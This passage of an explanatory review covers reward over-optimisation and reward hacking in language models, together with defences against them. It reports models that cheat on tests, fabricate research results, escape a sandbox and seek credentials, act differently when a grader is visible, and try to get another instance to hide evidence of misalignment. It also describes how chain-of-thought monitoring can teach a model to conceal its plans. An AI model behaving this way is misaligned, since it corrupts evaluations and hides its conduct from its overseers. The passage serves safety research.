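$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constant a sets the early gain, and b sets how fast over-optimisation reduces it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If a were 1 and b were 0.2, for example, the peak would come at a divergence of 6.25. For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n−1)/n, so reaching that peak would take about 1,400 answers per prompt. The reinforcement-learning curve falls more slowly and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing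 results for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed that it held for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and more training data both led to higher gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but making four passes through the same comparisons was no better than making one. A larger policy, with six billion parameters, gained less from optimisation than the smaller one because it started from a better position, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

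Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed around zero. Then an answer with proxy score s has an expected gold score of

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gold} \mid \text{proxy} = s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the two variances are equal, an answer with a proxy score of 3 has an expected gold score of 1.5, compared with 1.0 for an answer with a proxy score of 2. Under this assumption, more optimisation always raises the expected gold score a little. The gold score can fall only if the proxy's errors are distributed differently, for example if the proxy greatly overrates a few kinds of answer, as in the small case above.

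These results are dated, since every model in the experiment belonged to the GPT-3 series. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used the same design with a newer gold model of 70 billion parameters and newer proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They derived a new scaling law from information theory that fit the measurements with an R² of 97% to 99%. It held across model sizes and noise levels, both for best-of-n and for shifting the policy's probabilities towards high-reward answers. In both studies, though, the gold standard is also a model, so the curves measure how one model fails to copy another. A proxy for real human preferences could fail earlier or later than these curves suggest.

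### The same curve without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that direct preference optimisation (DPO) also suffers from overoptimisation, even though it has no separate reward model and never searches for high-scoring answers. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC (the sequence likelihood calibration method). They tried seven values of beta for each loss and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

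With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The 6.9-billion-parameter runs with the weakest constraint peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse, so even a single pass through the pairs was too much. The smallest model began to over-optimise almost at once. IPO declined less than the other two losses and showed little or no decline at the largest size, which fits its finite target for the gap between two answers.

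The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted the win rates here, although a simple quadratic in d did about as well. Correcting for length did not remove the hump and may have made it worse, so DPO can't be exploiting length alone.

The cause appears to be that the loss constrains only the relative probability of the two answers in each preference pair, and a dataset contains a tiny fraction of the answers a model could give. Many policies therefore fit the pairs equally well, including some that put their probability on answers that appear in no pair. Likelihood displacement can produce such a policy. However, Rafailov and colleagues found that some drop in the probability of the preferred answers accompanied better summaries, and that quality declined only after the drop passed a certain point.

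Their most useful finding for a developer is that, among models of the same size, neither the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs nor the training loss had a visible relation to the win rate. A developer therefore can't tell where the win rate peaks from the numbers that DPO training produces.

### Reward hacking beyond the task

Over-optimisation looks different when a model acts in a software environment. An agent asked to repair a program might change the tests instead of the code and earn the same reward. Exame's *Quando a IA trapaceia* (2026), an introduction for general readers, stresses that "reward hacking" implies no human intention to cheat. The term describes the result of a badly specified task or a check with a gap in it.

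Training a model on a faulty task can damage its behaviour elsewhere. In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues reported that a model they had trained to write insecure code also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Insecure code is not itself a reward hack, so the result left open whether learning to exploit a reward would have the same effect.

Anthropic tested this in August 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the company trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments it could find, which rewarded cheating, and called it "Hacker Opus". The model cheated readily on benchmarks. It also hacked in a replica of the conditions under which OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face in July. Exame adds that the model broke out of an isolated area and tried to obtain credentials in simulated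 cybersecurity tests.

Outside such settings, the bad behaviour spread much less widely than in the Evans experiment. On alignment tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, Hacker Opus did no worse than the ordinary model. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, and to escape to the open internet when someone urged it to. But Anthropic could get the model to do the things it had otherwise refused by telling it in the prompt that the answer would be graded and putting a clearly visible grader in the environment.

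So the model had apparently learned to behave differently depending on whether a grader is present. This is less worrying than if it had learned to misbehave in general, but it only helps if the model does not treat real tasks as graded ones. An agent whose work is scored automatically may have good reason to think it is being graded. Anthropic designed the experiment to produce this behaviour, so the result does not show how often ordinary training produces it.

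### Measured ability when the model cheats

Reward hacking also makes it harder to find out what a model can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) ran its software tasks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested on the same set-up. It counts as cheating any attempt to raise the score by exploiting faults in the test environment or by using strategies that the task rules out. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

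| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | outside the reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR treats none of the three as a robust measurement. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why that interval is so wide. How often a model cheats may also depend on the wording of the instructions, not only on the model.

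OpenAI also acknowledged the behaviour in its system card (the safety document published with a model), which R&D World quotes as reporting "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". Neither account links the cheating to particular rewards in training, though a model that had earned rewards by cheating would be expected to behave this way.

Later models differ widely. In December 2026, Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reported results from Gray Swan, an AI security company that measures reward hacking among other risks:

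| Model | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

A gap that large suggests that how a developer trains a model makes a big difference. However, the figure for Astra comes from only 25 scenarios, and some users describe the model quite differently. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which often isn't what the user wanted. Both accounts could be true, because a model can stop breaking the rules of a test and still tailor its answers to the grader within those rules, and the second behaviour is much harder to count.

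### A model that chooses its own reward

All the rewards so far were designed for a specific aim, whether a correct answer, a useful reply or a passed test. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, used a reward with no specified aim. The experiment trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, on 2,400 prompts, mostly about the model itself, along with moral dilemmas and questions about the risks of AI. After each answer, a follow-up prompt asked the model for a reward from 0 to 9 without giving any criteria, and GRPO used that number as the reward for the answer.

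In 30 runs, the follow-up only asked what reward the model would give its response. In another 30, it told the model that it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself. Each run lasted 600 steps, with four prompts per step and 16 answers per prompt. The rating itself earned a reward only for being a valid number, so training did not directly encourage high ratings.

Each of the 60 runs produced a different result. Some models claimed human-like feelings, some expressed bliss or love for the universe, and others spoke as Party loyalists or wrote streams of hyphenated nonsense. Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba, but afterwards the identities it claimed ranged from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China. In some runs, the model learned the obvious exploit of filling its answers with self-praise, for example by calling an answer "a complete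 and well-structured draft" that deserved full marks.

The way GRPO calculates advantages helps to explain why the runs turned out differently. Before training, the model gave a single valid number in only 71 of 248 trials of the plain grading question, and 42 of those numbers were nines. Ratings that bunch near the top carry little information, but GRPO magnifies small differences between them by dividing by their standard deviation. If fifteen answers get 8 and one gets 9, that answer gets an advantage of 3.87, the same as a lone correct answer among sixteen would get from an answer key. Training makes whatever was unusual about that answer more likely, and the model then rates answers that resemble it. All the runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, so small random differences in sampling could have made them diverge.

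The models' claims about feelings should not be read as reports of an inner state. The untrained model always denied having feelings, being conscious or suffering. Many trained versions claimed feelings or consciousness, but many of them had also started to answer "Yes" to almost any question, and Zhong had to filter those out to get a meaningful count. The model's answer also depended on the random seed.

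Zhong calls the work a toy project. It used a single model with two billion parameters, and most of the design choices were not tested separately. Runs with random ratings would show how much of the drift comes from the model's own judgement and how much would happen under any noisy reward. The experiment is still a useful extreme case because nothing constrained the ratings, whereas the self-rewarding model of Yuan and colleagues based its judgements on five written criteria and a set of human rankings.

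### Slowing down and stopping early

The KL penalty is the standard defence. In the small case, a beta near 0.6 would have been ideal, but that is hard to know in advance. Gao and colleagues found that at any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty did no more than stopping training early would have done. They warn that this result could depend on their settings. In tests of majority-vote training, a self-rewarding method, the penalty only delayed collapse.

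For early stopping to work, the developer needs a measurement from outside the training loop that shows when to stop. An outside judge can provide this measurement, as Claude 2 did for Yuan and colleagues, if it doesn't share the policy's biases.

People can also provide the outside measurement, but it matters which answers they read. In the small case, a random sample of 30 answers from the starting model has only a 3% chance of including an exploit. The chance is 30% at beta 1 and 96% at beta 0.5, where quality has already begun to fall. Reading the highest-scoring answers is far more efficient. At beta 1, a set of 1,000 answers contains about 12 exploits, and these score highest, so the top 30 answers would include them all. Checks should therefore continue during training and concentrate on the highest-scoring answers.

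Rentschler and Roberts ran the closest test of this on a self-rewarding loop, in which they gave the judge a few known answers. The method worked, which makes adding a small amount of ground truth the best-supported defence for loops in which a model judges itself.

### Better reward models

A developer can also try to make the reward harder to exploit. A reward ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the results, for example by taking the lowest score. If one model gives the exploit in the small case 3 and another gives it −1, taking the lowest score removes the problem, but averaging gives 1, which makes the exploit as attractive as a good answer. If both models give it 3, neither rule helps. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Rentschler and Roberts tried a panel of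 judges, but it didn't prevent collapse.

A different approach is to look for a reward model's mistakes before the policy finds them. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, do this with a method called REFORM:

1. Select the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranks most confidently, because earlier work suggests that these have the most influence on it.
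2. Have a policy that matches the human preferences write variants of the good answers, and use the reward model to steer the writing towards low scores.
3. Have a policy trained on reversed preferences write variants of the bad answers, and steer these towards high scores.
4. Keep the variants that the reward model ranks on the wrong side of the original pair.
5. Add them to the data with the correct label and train the reward model again.

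For Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, this raised the number of pairs from 42,537 to 46,790. The retrained reward model, based on Mistral 7B, was on average less easily misled by padding, repetition, misspelling and capital letters. Its accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7%, and on a second dataset from 68.8% to 67.0%. With 512 test pairs, each of these figures has a standard error of about 2 points, so the drop in accuracy is small and possibly zero. Policies trained with the new reward model, by PPO or DPO, were at least as good as those trained with the old one.

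REFORM finds examples of mistakes but not the reasons for them, and Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim that it finds every mistake. They tested it on human preference data, not on a self-rewarding loop, where it would be awkward to use. Labelling the variants correctly requires knowing which answers are really good, and in a self-rewarding loop that knowledge comes from the same judge whose mistakes REFORM is supposed to find. A few thousand human-labelled pairs might be enough to solve this problem, but that would have to be tested.

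Refreshing the reward model means retraining it as the policy changes, so that it learns about the answers the policy now writes. A model that judges itself is refreshed automatically. This can help, as it did when Zhao and colleagues computed self-certainty with the current policy instead of a frozen one. But a refresh without new information can also shift the judge toward the policy, as it did in Zhong's runs. Moonshot AI updated the judge on tasks with checkable answers, which at least adds outside information.

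When majority votes supply the reward, collapse removes the variety in a model's answers, so researchers have tried to preserve that variety directly. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) compares majority voting with EVOL-RL, using Qwen3-4B-Base and the MATH-500 problems without their answers. Voting alone shortened the model's reasoning and made it solve fewer problems when it had several attempts. EVOL-RL kept the reasoning varied and improved accuracy. Few other defences have been tested directly on a label-free loop. Variety preserves correct minority answers, but it doesn't show which minority answers are correct.

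### Leaving the reasoning ungraded

Modern models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer, and a monitor can often detect cheating there. If developers lower the reward whenever the reasoning reveals a plan to cheat, the model may learn to hide the plan rather than stop cheating, because either change avoids the penalty. Developers can avoid this pressure to hide cheating by letting a monitor read the reasoning but basing the reward only on the result.

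METR counts OpenAI's restraint on this point among its good safety practices. METR was somewhat reassured by GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour, because if training had taught the model to hide its intentions, it would probably have hidden this too. METR would worry more about a future model that showed much less misbehaviour, since it might only have learned to avoid detection. The incidents OpenAI shared included attempts by the model to get another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment.

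This defence is hard to apply to some self-rewarding methods. A judge that scores a mathematical solution usually reads the working, and the step-by-step method of Zhang and colleagues rewards only the working. Hiding it would remove much of what the judge needs to recognise a correct solution. A developer could separate private reasoning from the solution written for the judge and grade only the solution. However, METR's observations come from a finished commercial model, so they don't show how well this would work when the judge and the policy are the same model.
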